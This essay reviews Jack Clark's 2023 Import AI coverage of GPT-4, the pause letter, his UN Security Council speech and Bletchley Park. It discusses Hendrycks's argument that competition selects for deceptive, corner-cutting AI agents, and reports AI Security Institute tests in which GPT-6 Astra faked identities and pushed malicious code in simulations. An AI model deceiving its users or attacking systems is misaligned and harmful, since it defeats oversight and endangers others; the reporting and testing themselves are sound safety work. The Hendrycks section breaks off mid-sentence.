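# Import AI in 2023: Jack Clark on GPT-4, the pause letter and the risk of extinction

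## The newsletter, its author and GPT-4 as political power

Import AI is a weekly newsletter about artificial intelligence research. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, writes it as a hobby, and in May 2026 it was in its tenth year. In *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026) said he reads research papers until he thinks he understands them, then writes a summary of each and a note on why it matters. Most of his opinions appear in these notes, which are usually headed "Why this matters". An issue contains several such items and ends with a very short science fiction story in which he imagines where the technology might lead. Clark says on the newsletter's page that its purpose is to make a fast-moving technical world "legible" to many people.

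In 2022 the OECD put Import AI's readership at more than 25,000. *Commissioner — Jack Clark*, a 2026 biography from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, gives a figure of more than 100,000 a week. The 2023 issues probably reached tens of thousands of people.

Clark came to AI from journalism. He covered data systems for the technology site The Register for 19 months, worked at Bloomberg for two years from August 2014, and then joined OpenAI as strategy and communications director (Roush, 2016, *Ex-Bloomberg reporter joins artificial intelligence company*). He became OpenAI's policy director, then left and co-founded Anthropic in 2021. From 2021 to 2024, according to his website, he also sat on the committee that advises the US government on AI. He now leads the Anthropic Institute, which Anthropic set up to study and report on the social effects of frontier models, the most capable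 general-purpose models of their time.

So Clark had a commercial stake in his subject. Anthropic opened its own assistant, Claude, to customers on 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4 (*Introducing Claude*, 2023). The Decoder's *Anthropic introduces Claude, an AI assistant trained by an AI* described it as a direct competitor to OpenAI's models. A company that sells such a model benefits from talk of how powerful these models are. The independent developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that he tends to ignore grand predictions from labs that are raising money and trying to influence policy, but he made a partial exception for Clark because of the newsletter. That exception has some merit, because anyone can check ten years of the newsletter's summaries against the papers.

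Five events made AI risk a public and diplomatic matter in 2023:

- 14 March: OpenAI releases GPT-4.
- 22 March: the date on an open letter calling for a pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4.
- 30 May: AI researchers and executives sign a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction.
- 18 July: Clark addresses the UN Security Council.
- 1–2 November: governments and AI companies meet at Bletchley Park in England.

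### What nobody knew about GPT-4

Issue 321 came out on 21 March, a week after GPT-4. The newsletter had seldom covered OpenAI's releases, and Clark explained in *Import AI 321* that he used to work there and that the company got so much coverage that he had little to add. He did not mention in the item that he now worked for a competitor, which had released its own product a week earlier. He had been more open in *Import AI 320*, where he described Anthropic as "a place that influences AI timelines" and counted himself among the people who influence them.

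GPT-4 is a large language model, a program trained to predict the next fragment of a text, and it could take both images and words as input. It scored in the top tenth of test-takers on a simulated bar exam, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), while its predecessor GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom tenth. OpenAI left out the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computing used in training, the makeup of the data and the training method, citing competition and safety. Clark could therefore tell his readers only that this was a bigger model trained on more data, and that nobody outside OpenAI knew by how much.

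Clark next argued that GPT-4 had a *capability overhang*, meaning abilities that a released model already has but that neither its makers nor its users have yet found. He reasoned that scaling up had improved the model on many hard tests at once. The model could also take a new kind of input and much longer documents, and nobody had time before release to try all the ways these combined with the general improvement. People would find the cleverer uses by experiment, over months and years. Some of the uses still to be found would be harmful, so nobody could know the full range of misuse at release.

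OpenAI did predict some of GPT-4's performance in advance. Its engineers fitted a curve, L(C) = aC^b + c, to the results of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing, and used it to predict GPT-4's final loss with high accuracy. Here L is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen; C is the computing used in training; a and b are constants fitted to the smaller models; and c is the part of the loss that no amount of computing removes. The engineers made a similar prediction for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, but they left out the 15 hardest problems, and GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. Some abilities remained hard to predict. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, where a model must judge whether a bet was sensible from its odds and ignore how it turned out, larger models had been doing worse than smaller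 ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Clark wrote that OpenAI and its partners did not "have a clue" about the true extent of what GPT-4 could do. That is too strong for average performance but seems about right for particular abilities, because a loss is one number for a whole body of text and does not show which tasks a lower number makes possible. It is even less informative about what the model can do when connected to other tools. Within a month, Clark described an example in *Import AI 325*. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had connected GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to web search, a code runner and laboratory equipment, creating a system that could plan and carry out chemistry experiments. OpenAI had asked outside specialists to attack the model before release to look for dangerous uses, but a group of testers can try only a small part of what the public will.

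### Power held by one company

Clark wrote that GPT-4 was "more interesting to me as a political artifact than a technical artifact". He argued that GPT-4 can do a wide range of knowledge work and that one private company controlled access to it. Whoever holds a model's weights, the numbers fixed in training that make up the model, can run it, and only that company held GPT-4's. Everyone else had to use an API, which let their software send requests to the company's computers under controls the company chose. As economic life comes to depend on the model, Clark argued, its owner gains unelected power over other people. He called this "hard power politics rendered via computation" and expected a political reaction once the world noticed. As evidence that the effects had begun, he pointed to schools and universities, which ChatGPT had already changed.

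The weakest part of Clark's argument is the term "hard power", which in international relations means getting one's way by force or payment. In March 2023 OpenAI could raise a price, forbid a use or cut off a customer, but the customer would have gone back to working as they had in February. Such leverage grows with dependence, and customers depended on GPT-4 very little yet. The claim overstates GPT-4's power in its first week. It has held up better as a forecast of where such models were heading, and Clark's talk of snapbacks to come suggests he partly meant it as one.

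Clark wrote that GPT-4 was less like ordinary subscription software than like a large refinery run by one of the giant oil companies at the start of the oil age. The comparison fits the cost of building such models. In the same issue he reported that Adept, a start-up training models to operate computer programs, had raised $350 million, and he likened such firms to factories. The political side of the comparison is only partly right. The US Supreme Court did order the break-up of Standard Oil in 1911, but Clark also traced the formation of intelligence services to the old refineries. That claim is much harder to defend, because Britain set up its service in 1909 largely out of fear of German spies.

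A refinery is harder to copy than a model, though, because weights leak and a model's answers can help train an imitation (the same issue had a $600 example). Refineries also last. Standard Oil controlled around nine-tenths of American refining by about 1880, and it still had refineries to divide up when the court acted three decades later.

GPT-4 had no such run, and newer models have long since surpassed it. In his 2026 lecture, Clark traced recent progress from the bar exam of March 2023 through gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds previously unknown flaws in software. In autumn 2026, he reported in *Import AI 480* that a research system running an unreleased Anthropic model had proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a problem about the limits of quantum computers that had been open since 2008.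 A government that set out in 2023 to control GPT-4 would have ended up controlling an obsolete model. The company, with its computers, staff and customers, lasts long enough for politics to respond to it, so Clark's argument is stronger when applied to OpenAI than to GPT-4.

### The state's computers

If frontier models are a form of power, governments are likely to want some of it. The same issue reported on an essay by James Phillips, a former science and technology adviser to the UK Prime Minister, who thought Western governments were handing the development of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do most of the cognitive work a human can do, to a few American companies. He thought it might arrive within the decade.

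Phillips wrote that OpenAI was training GPT-4 and its successors on tens of thousands of the best GPUs, the chips used to train AI, for months at a time. The whole UK public sector had fewer than 1,000 of that grade, shared across every field of science. One private lab in California was thus using at least 25 times the computing power available to the British state on a single model. OpenAI had not disclosed its hardware, so its side of the comparison is an estimate, but even a large error would still leave it with far more computing power.

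Phillips wanted the UK to buy computing on the scale of the leading American labs, choose projects for it with help from people who had worked at the frontier, and build an elite public laboratory. Clark thought this sensible for any country, but his comment on it was gloomier than his comment on GPT-4. He wrote that when forces outside government acquire hard power, the historical result has been either "messy revolutions" or a wild overreaction by the state. His oil example from the previous item fits neither, because an antitrust case is a slow and lawful way to reduce a company's power. Regulation and public ownership are other lawful ways.

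By October 2023, the British government had put £100 million towards AI chips and was reportedly acquiring 5,000 from Nvidia under a plan first announced in March, according to *Government orders 5,000 gpus for ‘britgpt’* (2023). That would increase the state's stock at least fivefold, to about a fifth of what one lab had used for one model, on Phillips's figures. Isambard-AI, a facility at the University of Bristol that now runs thousands of GPUs, is "billed as the UK's first AI research resource", according to Times Higher Education's *The UK can’t continue its shambolic stop-go approach to supercomputing*.

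The larger ambition has faded. In *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* (2025), the Tony Blair Institute argued that the UK, with about 3 per cent of the world's computing power, should concentrate on using frontier models rather than competing to train them. That is reasonable given the budget, but it means accepting the dependence Phillips warned about. In *UK Sovereign AI* (2026), the University of Bristol acknowledged that the public sector still relied heavily on American-owned technology.

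### Who sets the values

Clark's use of "political" covered more than computing power. In April 2023 he returned to his phrase about GPT-4 and admitted that he had spent too little time on how language models carry their makers' values and how wide use magnifies those values. He was responding to Hannes Bajohr's essay *Whoever Controls Language Models Controls Politics*. Bajohr saw the danger in the privatisation of language technology rather than in malicious machines. He expected political opinion to form increasingly through this technology, while a few companies answerable only to shareholders made the decisions about it. Clark agreed, and expected these "ideological engines" to make culture drift much as social media had.

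The claim that an owner can give a model a political character needs separate evidence from the claim that a model's character influences its users. Grok, the chat model from Elon Musk's company xAI, is an obvious example of the first. According to *Propaganda is All You Need* (2024), Musk had it built to oppose mainstream models he found too "woke", and its answers lean towards conservative or far-right views. For the second, Olejnik, who writes on security and influence operations, quotes a study across three countries in which conversations with language models meaningfully changed voters' attitudes and voting intentions. That study tested persuasion in a conversation, so it only indirectly supports Bajohr's worry about slow change across a whole culture, which is harder to measure.

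Clark ended the item by quoting Bajohr's view that there is "much to be said" for public control of such systems. He left out the next sentence, in which Bajohr says that the last resort, taken to its logical conclusion, would be expropriation. Boucher, a blogger who found the essay through the newsletter, did quote it. Clark arguably should have included it too, since he co-founded a company that stood to be expropriated.

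Both men also treat "public control" with too little care in these passages. Transferring a model from shareholders to a government helps democracy only if the government is itself under democratic control. Roberts's *How government control of media influences large language models* presents six studies showing that state control of the media already influences what models produce, because state-controlled text ends up in the training data.

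Clark proposed a milder remedy than Bajohr's. *Import AI 451* (Clark, 2026) returned to the subject with an essay by Andy Hall, a Stanford political economist who hopes that AI delegates might watch politicians on a citizen's behalf and advise on how to vote. Hall had the same reservation as Bajohr, since the delegates would run on infrastructure owned by a small number of private companies, and a voter's delegate might favour a policy that its operator dislikes. Clark called for transparency rules and for standard channels through which outsiders could gather data on the companies' systems and help steer them, which would leave ownership unchanged.

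### Would rivals dilute the power?

All of this assumes that few companies can build such models and that the rest of the world cannot easily get an equivalent. George Orwell argued that complex and expensive weapons such as tanks favour despotism, while muskets and rifles are democratic. Stanley (2025), in *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI*, recalled that when ChatGPT appeared, language models looked to him much like tanks. The main objection to Clark is that they were closer to rifles, because competitors would catch up, others would release open weights (model parameters that anyone can download, run and modify), and no company would keep control of the technology for long.

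Clark had more or less made this objection himself one issue earlier. The weights of LLaMA, a family of models from Facebook, had just leaked, and people were running the smaller ones on laptops. Once that is possible, he wrote, it is "basically 'game over' from a control-regulation perspective". He expected superintelligence to have vast political consequences. He did not predict whether the well-funded labs or the scattered open-source groups would reach it first, but a week later he wrote about GPT-4 as though the labs had won.

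By 2026 the gap can be measured, usually by how long ago the best closed models performed as well as the best open ones do now. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into a single index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on 3 December the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Other estimates are longer. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which developers cannot train for. In computer security, Barry puts the lag at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and the UK's AI institute estimated four to seven months, as Semafor reported in *Open-weight AI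 models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

The objection now holds fully for GPT-4. Anyone with suitable hardware can download a far better model, and no company's power depends on holding GPT-4's weights. The objection also seriously weakens the idea of a single owner. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that open models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the same coding and agent tasks that took Anthropic past $65 billion in annualised revenue. Governments could still block open models, but Mozilla noted in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that the US government had debated a ban on open weights and decided against it.

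Control of the most capable models has not spread in the same way. In a September 2026 ranking that Mozilla reproduced, the top four models are closed and the next four are open. The lag figures probably understate how far open models trail, since they compare them only with closed models that the public can use. Anthropic, for example, had not released the model that produced the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. "A single private sector actor" was wrong within a year or two, but Bajohr's "few companies" is still a fair description of who reaches new capabilities first.

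How much it matters to get there first depends on what a lead of a few months makes possible. It makes almost no difference to a firm choosing software to summarise contracts. In computer security, a lab that can find flaws half a year before anyone else can decide whose systems get repaired in time. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a more extreme scenario, in which AI speeds up its own development so sharply that the first project to get there could disarm every rival and determine the world's future alone. This is speculative, as Forethought says, but if it is even roughly right, a lag of only four months is not reassuring.

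A more modest case comes from 2026. The blogger Zvi, in *AI #165*, partly credited Mythos with improving relations between the White House and Anthropic, Clark's own company, after the two had been at odds. If he is right, the White House became willing to listen to Anthropic again partly because of a model the company had built. That is closer to what Clark meant by political power than anything OpenAI could do with GPT-4 in March 2023.

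## Warnings of extinction and the call for a pause

Clark's worry about unelected power also appears in an open letter dated 22 March 2023, the day after his issue on GPT-4. The letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from new technology. It complained of "unelected tech leaders" and called on every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

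### What the letter asked for

The pause had to be public and verifiable and include every major developer. If the labs did not agree quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outside auditors would check. Any system that followed the rules should be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue.

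The letter argued for a pause on the grounds that AI was becoming competitive with people at general tasks, and that labs were racing to build systems nobody could understand, predict or reliably control. The risks it listed ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to nonhuman minds that might replace humanity. It also quoted OpenAI's statement that labs might at some point need independent review before training new systems, and said that point had come.

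The pause letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May. Yoshua Bengio, a winner of computing's Turing Award, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, had advised on the text and signed it. Elon Musk and the economist Daron Acemoglu also signed, as did Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who warned the UN about the risk of extinction that July. The institute's list of prominent signatories includes three DeepMind researchers but nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic. Clark is not on the list either, and he probably did not sign, since he wrote in June that he had "something of an aversion to signing onto stuff".

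Critics attacked the letter from both sides within days. Its first footnote cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. They replied on 31 March that the letter dwelt on hypothetical future minds and neglected what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power. The Future of Life Institute answered the same day, in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), that the two concerns do not exclude each other and that it had supported the EU's AI Act. Later evidence on public opinion supports the institute. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran survey experiments with more than 10,000 people and found that headlines about AI catastrophe raised worry about catastrophe without lowering worry about immediate harms. But lawmakers have limited time, so the critics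 could still be right about legislation.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote in Time that he had not signed the pause letter because it asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite worldwide halt. MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, did sign.

The institute more or less conceded the point about six months. It said the regulators, audits and liability rules it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer", and that a pause could help build the political will for them. It also said that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. These two replies are hard to reconcile, because a pause short enough to keep rivals from catching up is probably too short to set up a regulator. The second reply is also weaker now that open models are only a few months behind, because developers who ignored a six-month halt could draw level.

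The institute suggested using the total computing in a training run to decide what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, but OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's total. The "very small pool of actors" the institute hoped to persuade was also growing. In June, Clark (2023) named ten organisations with large language models in *Import AI 333* and added "and more", though few of them could have beaten GPT-4. By 10 July, more than halfway through the proposed pause, Clark (2023) was reporting in *Import AI 334* that Inflection, one of the newer companies, had raised $1.3 billion and planned a cluster of 22,000 of Nvidia's best chips.

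Clark wrote little about the letter in Import AI. Issue 322 came out on 27 March, before the letter drew public notice. He did not mention it in issue 323 a week later, nor in issues 325, 327, 328 or 331 to 335. The same issues cover a newspaper essay, a resignation and the extinction statement, so a preference for research papers does not explain the omission. His employer was one of the labs that the letter asked to stop. Had he discussed the letter, he would have had to say whether his employer should do so.

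### Hendrycks's argument from selection

The main warning in *Import AI 323* came from Dan Hendrycks, an AI researcher who had built tests of how well models write code, reason and understand law. His paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* argues that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, and that a future driven by them will have little room for human values. An agent here is an AI system that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal. Clark set out the argument at length and insisted that Hendrycks was "not a crank", but did not test the premises.

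The argument starts from competition among developers. Companies want profit and governments want security, so both will adopt the most effective agents they can find and hand them more and more decisions. Whoever keeps a person checking every step falls behind. Aviation is a good counterexample, because aircraft makers compete hard but none can save money by skipping the certification that regulators require of them all. So the premise holds only where such rules are missing or some rivals escape them. AI was roughly in that position in 2023, and the Future of Life Institute similarly said that the labs would like a pause but might feel unable to stop alone.

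Competition then selects among the agents. Developers produce variants, customers adopt some and drop others, and new versions inherit much from old ones, so traits that help a model spread become more common. The obvious objection is that this is closer to breeding than to natural selection. People turned wolves into dogs by keeping the tamer ones, and developers can likewise retrain a model whose behaviour they dislike. The Price equation, a standard result in evolutionary theory, separates the two effects:

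change in the average trait = Cov(w, z)/W + E(w × d)/W

Here z is how much of a trait, such as willingness to deceive, a model has; w is the number of successors it leaves; W is the average of w; d is how much the trait changes between a model and its successors; and E is an average over all models. Cov(w, z) is positive when models with more of the trait leave more successors. The first term is selection, and the second covers whatever developers change by retraining.

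Suppose half the models are honest (z = 0) and leave one successor each, while half are deceptive (z = 1) and leave three. Without retraining, average deceptiveness rises from 0.5 to 0.75 in one generation. If retraining halves the trait in every successor, the average falls to 0.375, even though deceptive models still leave more successors. Hendrycks's argument therefore depends on retraining being weak, and for some traits it may be. A breeder can see whether a dog bites, but a customer who can see that an agent finished the job often can't see whether it cut corners.

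The step to selfish traits seems to me*n*

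## Misuse, unpredictability and testing: the UN Security Council and Bletchley Park

On 18 July 2023, seven weeks after the statement on extinction, the UN Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI. Britain, which held the Council's presidency that month, called the meeting. Its prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had announced in June that Britain would host an AI safety summit in the autumn, and Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes the meeting as part of the same campaign. James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, chaired the meeting. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, spoke first, followed by Clark on video and then Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who had signed the pause letter.

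In *Letter dated 14 July 2023 from the Permanent Representative*, Britain's ambassador, Woodward (2023), had asked the members how they could promote safe AI and still gain from it, how the UN could use AI in its own peace work and with what precautions, and how the Council could monitor and prevent the risk that AI would make conflicts worse. She also wrote that leading experts had warned that more general AI, not yet developed, might endanger humanity, so Clark could have talked about extinction without straying from the agenda.

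### Clark's case for testing

Clark started with who builds AI. A decade earlier, the English company DeepMind had taught a program to play Space Invaders and Pong. By 2023, he said, the same techniques could beat military pilots in simulated air combat and stabilise the plasma in fusion reactors. Companies had the computers, data and capital to build such systems, so they would probably keep deciding how the technology developed. The official transcript, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), records his main message: "we cannot leave the development of artificial intelligence solely to private-sector actors". He wanted governments to build *state capacity*, meaning their own staff, computers and expertise for understanding and testing AI.

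He traced the threat to peace and security to misuse and unpredictability, and added that it was fragile to have so few developers.

His example of misuse was a system that helps scientists understand biology but may also help someone make a biological weapon. The two uses draw on much the same knowledge. Knowing how a virus gets into human cells, for instance, is useful both to someone designing a vaccine and to someone who wants a more infectious virus. A developer therefore can't simply remove the dangerous knowledge and keep the rest. The likelihood of an attack also depends on materials, equipment and practical skill. In an assessment that October, the British government judged that terrorists' dependence on physical supply chains would "almost certainly" continue to hold back sophisticated physical attacks.

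To explain unpredictability, Clark compared AI developers to people building engines without understanding the science of combustion. They can make the engine run, but they have no theory for predicting when it will fail. Users will find applications that the developers did not foresee, which is the capability overhang he had described in GPT-4. A released model may also have subtle faults that never appeared in the laboratory.

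The comparison is close to the history of engines. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, some sixty years before Antoine Lavoisier explained combustion, and engineers later made boilers safer partly by testing them under pressure. This supports Clark's remedy, because it suggests that testing can help before there is a good theory. But a boiler works within a known range of pressures, while people can type anything into a language model, so a test of a model covers a much smaller share of the conditions it will be used in.

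Clark then asked the Council to think of AI as a kind of labour that people can trade "at the speed of a computer". This labour was getting cheaper and more capable, and only companies were producing it. Whoever sells a substitute for labour becomes more influential over time, he said. This was his argument about GPT-4 as political power, put in terms of jobs. He also used the comparison to argue for *evaluation*, meaning tests of what an AI system can do, how people can misuse it and where it fails. Emergency services and armies test people rigorously before relying on them, and he argued for doing the same with AI.

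This is a good reason to test, but it makes testing sound easier than it is. A driving examiner can learn a lot in half an hour because people are alike in so many ways, and a learner who stops for one pedestrian will nearly always stop for the next. A model's abilities are more uneven, so success on one task is weaker evidence about a similar one. A flaw in a model is also present in every copy, so testing a model is more worthwhile than testing a single person, and missing a flaw does more harm.

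The last step concerned regulation. Nobody had standards, or even agreed best practices, for testing frontier models for discrimination, misuse or safety. This made it hard for governments to write rules that held companies to account, and it gave the companies an information advantage. Clark said that any sensible regulation would start with the ability to evaluate a system, and that any failed approach would start with grand ideas unsupported by measurements. He warned that without investment in evaluation, the world risked regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the companies they should restrain. He did not explain how, but one fairly obvious route is that an official who can't test a model has to ask the company what the model can do, and then bases the rule on the answer.

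"Any" is too strong, because a liability law can make a developer pay for harm without an official ever testing the model. Companies can also capture testing if they alone know how to design the tests, or if the cost keeps smaller rivals out. Anthropic's *Thoughts on the US Executive Order, G7 Code of Conduct* (2023) argues instead that independent tests help companies with fewer resources compete, because everyone faces the same evaluations. That seems right if the state pays for the tests, but doubtful if each developer has to.

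Testing was also convenient for Anthropic because, unlike a pause, it would let the company keep training and selling models while governments learned how to examine them.

### What Clark left out

The speech mentions neither extinction nor a pause, and the worst specific harm in it is a biological weapon. Yi Zeng, speaking next, told the Council that both near-term and long-term AI carry a risk of human extinction. He argued that in the near term, people have no way to protect themselves from AI that exploits human weaknesses. In the long term, he argued, nobody has given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect humankind, and finding one may take decades. He also insisted that current AI has no real understanding and is "not truly intelligent".

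Guterres was nearly as direct. In the *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he said that AI's own creators had warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks". He welcomed calls for a new UN body to govern AI, inspired by the likes of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The head of the UN and a Chinese academic both spoke more openly about extinction risk than Clark, who co-founded a frontier lab whose chief executive had signed the extinction statement in May.

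Clark's choice was reasonable in some ways. Mozambique's deputy foreign minister said that states should negotiate a treaty if credible evidence emerged that AI posed an existential risk, and evaluation is one way to gather that evidence. Guterres's proposal also met immediate opposition. *UN Security Council meeting on Artificial Intelligence on July 18, 2023* (Glenn, 2023) reported that Russia rejected supranational bodies to control AI, apparently fearing that Western powers would run them. But Clark could have recommended testing and still said what the worst outcome was, as Yi Zeng did while making his own modest proposal for a working group. By leaving it out, Clark gave the Council a milder picture of the risk than many people in his field held.

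The Associated Press made Clark sound harsher than he was. ClickOrlando ran its report as *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can't be trusted* (2023), and the headline continued "to guarantee AI safety". Clark did not say this. He used the word "trust" once, when he said that robust evaluation would let companies earn the trust of the world. The headline also omits his qualifier "solely", which mattered because he wanted governments to share in developing AI and to check the companies' work. The headline is not a wild distortion, since calling for outside tests implies that a company's word is not enough, but it makes him sound as if he was accusing his industry when he was proposing terms for it.

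### Safety or power first

In *AI Safety and Corporate Power*, Clark published the text of his speech with a preface that goes further than anything he told the Council. He names two central issues for AI this century, the safety of the technology and the political power that companies are accumulating by developing it. Clark thinks the two are linked, though many people in AI policy put safety first. He argues that if someone fully "solved" safety but left the power centralised, society would become so unstable that having solved safety "may not mean much". He calls this "somewhat controversial" and promises to write more about it.

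He gives no mechanism, but one is easy to imagine. A model that is perfectly safe, in the sense that it does what its owner wants, makes its owner more powerful. People who lose income and influence to that owner will resist, and rival governments may try to seize the technology or rush to build their own. Under that pressure, developers could abandon the safety methods they already have.

The case for putting safety first is that a loss of control over AI would be permanent. Concentrated power can often be reversed, since an American court broke up Standard Oil and many dictatorships have fallen. Humanity could not recover from extinction, or from an AI system that can prevent people from correcting it. On this view, the permanent danger should get money and attention first, even if it is the less likely of the two.

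This argument assumes that power will stay as reversible as it has been. Past rulers depended on soldiers, clerks and taxpayers, who could refuse to cooperate. If AI is labour that anyone with money can buy, a company or government with enough AI would need far fewer people, and refusing to cooperate would achieve less. Clark's description of AI as labour therefore supports his preface better than the instability he mentions there.

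The remedies also conflict. Releasing open weights spreads power, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. Putting all frontier development into one closely guarded project would make safety rules easier to enforce but concentrate power further. Safety probably has to come first when there is a risk of extinction, because spreading ownership of a model doesn't help if nobody can control it. Clark's point holds for models that people can control, because it matters a great deal who controls them.

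### Bletchley Park

Sunak's government published its risk papers shortly before the summit. In *Import AI 346*, which came out that week, Clark reported on an assessment that drew partly on work by the British intelligence services. The assessment concluded that over the next 18 months generative AI was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create wholly new ones, though it would sharply increase the speed and scale of some threats. Criminals would use it for fraud, ransomware and impersonation, and less skilled attackers would manage attacks that had been beyond them. Clark explained that the models are "everything machines", so a developer who sets out to build a system that can respond to any request also builds one that can respond to harmful requests.

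The same issue covered a speech that Sunak gave on 26 October. Sunak said that AI could make chemical or biological weapons easier to build and that, in the most unlikely and extreme cases, humanity could lose control of it completely. Clark admired the speech's "constructive pessimism" and listed Sunak's plans for a government institute to test new models, an international panel to report on the science, and almost £1 billion for a supercomputer. According to Reuters' *UK's Sunak says governments, not companies, should assess AI risks*, Sunak also said that companies should not be "marking their own homework", but that Britain would not "rush to regulate". Clark left out the less welcome second point, which meant that the government would learn to test models before it had any power to act on the results.

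The summit opened on 1 November. The 28 countries represented, including China, issued the Bletchley Declaration, which gives developers of unusually powerful AI "a particularly strong responsibility" for its safety. They also agreed to support an international assessment of the research on frontier AI. On the second day, ten countries, the EU and ten companies backed testing models before and after release, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Britain launched its AI Safety Institute to do some of this work. Information Age's *Bletchley Park AI summit takeaways* noted that the testing agreement was not legally binding and that China did not join it.

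Clark's two threats, misuse and unpredictability, each had a session on the first day. According to the chairs' notes in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), models such as GPT-4 made attacks "slightly easier" for less sophisticated people. Yi Zeng chaired the session on unpredictability, where participants concluded that models can connect to other systems in too many ways for anyone to foresee the results before release. The session on loss of control went beyond Clark's speech. Participants found that current models posed no existential risk, that nobody could rule one out for future models, and that a pause in some frontier development might be suitable. Concentration of power, the other half of Clark's preface, appears in one sentence of the notes on the science session.

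Little evidence suggests that Clark influenced any of this. Sunak had announced the summit six weeks before the UN speech. Anthropic's account names its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who presented the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety commitments that grow stricter as models become more capable. Anthropic also joined the testing agreement, and British government staff had already been testing its models in private. Anthropic called this the most technically sophisticated government engagement it had taken part in.

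In his next issue, *Import AI 347*, Clark was uneasy about some of the remedies proposed in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, a short paper by a group of academics that included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The paper called for companies and governments to spend a third of their AI research and development money on safety and ethical use. It also called for audits during training, monitoring of large computer clusters, regulators with the power to halt development, and possibly licences for powerful systems.

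Clark thought many of these proposals were sensible, but he wrote that most of them looked like a political response by "existing political incumbents" to a new entrant disrupting their power. The incumbents were trying to observe it and, if it was a threat, "nullify" it. He also blamed governments for the small number of frontier developers, because they had chosen not to invest in research and supercomputers.

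The reading fits governments better than it fits the authors, who were mostly university researchers with no power base for Anthropic to disrupt. Even where it describes a motive, it doesn't rebut the proposals, because a regulator may enjoy being able to halt a training run and the run may still be dangerous. The reading is also hard to reconcile with the July speech, in which Clark asked governments to develop ways to see into these systems and hold the companies accountable. Clark's employer, Anthropic, is also part of the new entrant he describes.

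Opinion of the summit was divided. Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that it had moved the world forward on AI safety. In King's College London's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), the academic Peta Masters worried that frontier developers have an interest in mystifying non-specialists, a concern close to Clark's point about the information advantage. ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025) records that by September 2025 Sunak, the summit's host, was seeking clearance for a paid post as a senior adviser to Anthropic, one of the companies under discussion. This gives some weight to the worry about capture, though it does not show that Anthropic influenced him in office.

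### Has testing restrained anyone?

The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, is the best test of Clark's proposal, and it has done well technically. In September 2026 it reported on simulations in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could attack software projects. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that the model created fake identities and pushed malicious code into simulated open-source projects, without touching any real system. Clark had warned the Council about this kind of behaviour, and the institute found it by testing.

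In December, the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which was designed to be secure and had no deliberate way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result is therefore stronger evidence of the model's ability than of what a customer could do with the public version. Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reported that the institute had expected its test to last "for a lot longer", so even full-time government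 testers failed to predict how fast the models would improve.

OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks before this report came out. The public response came from Britain's cyber security agency, which told organisations to reassess their resilience, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The warning is useful because companies that know what an attacker can do have some chance to prepare, but it places no limit on the developer.

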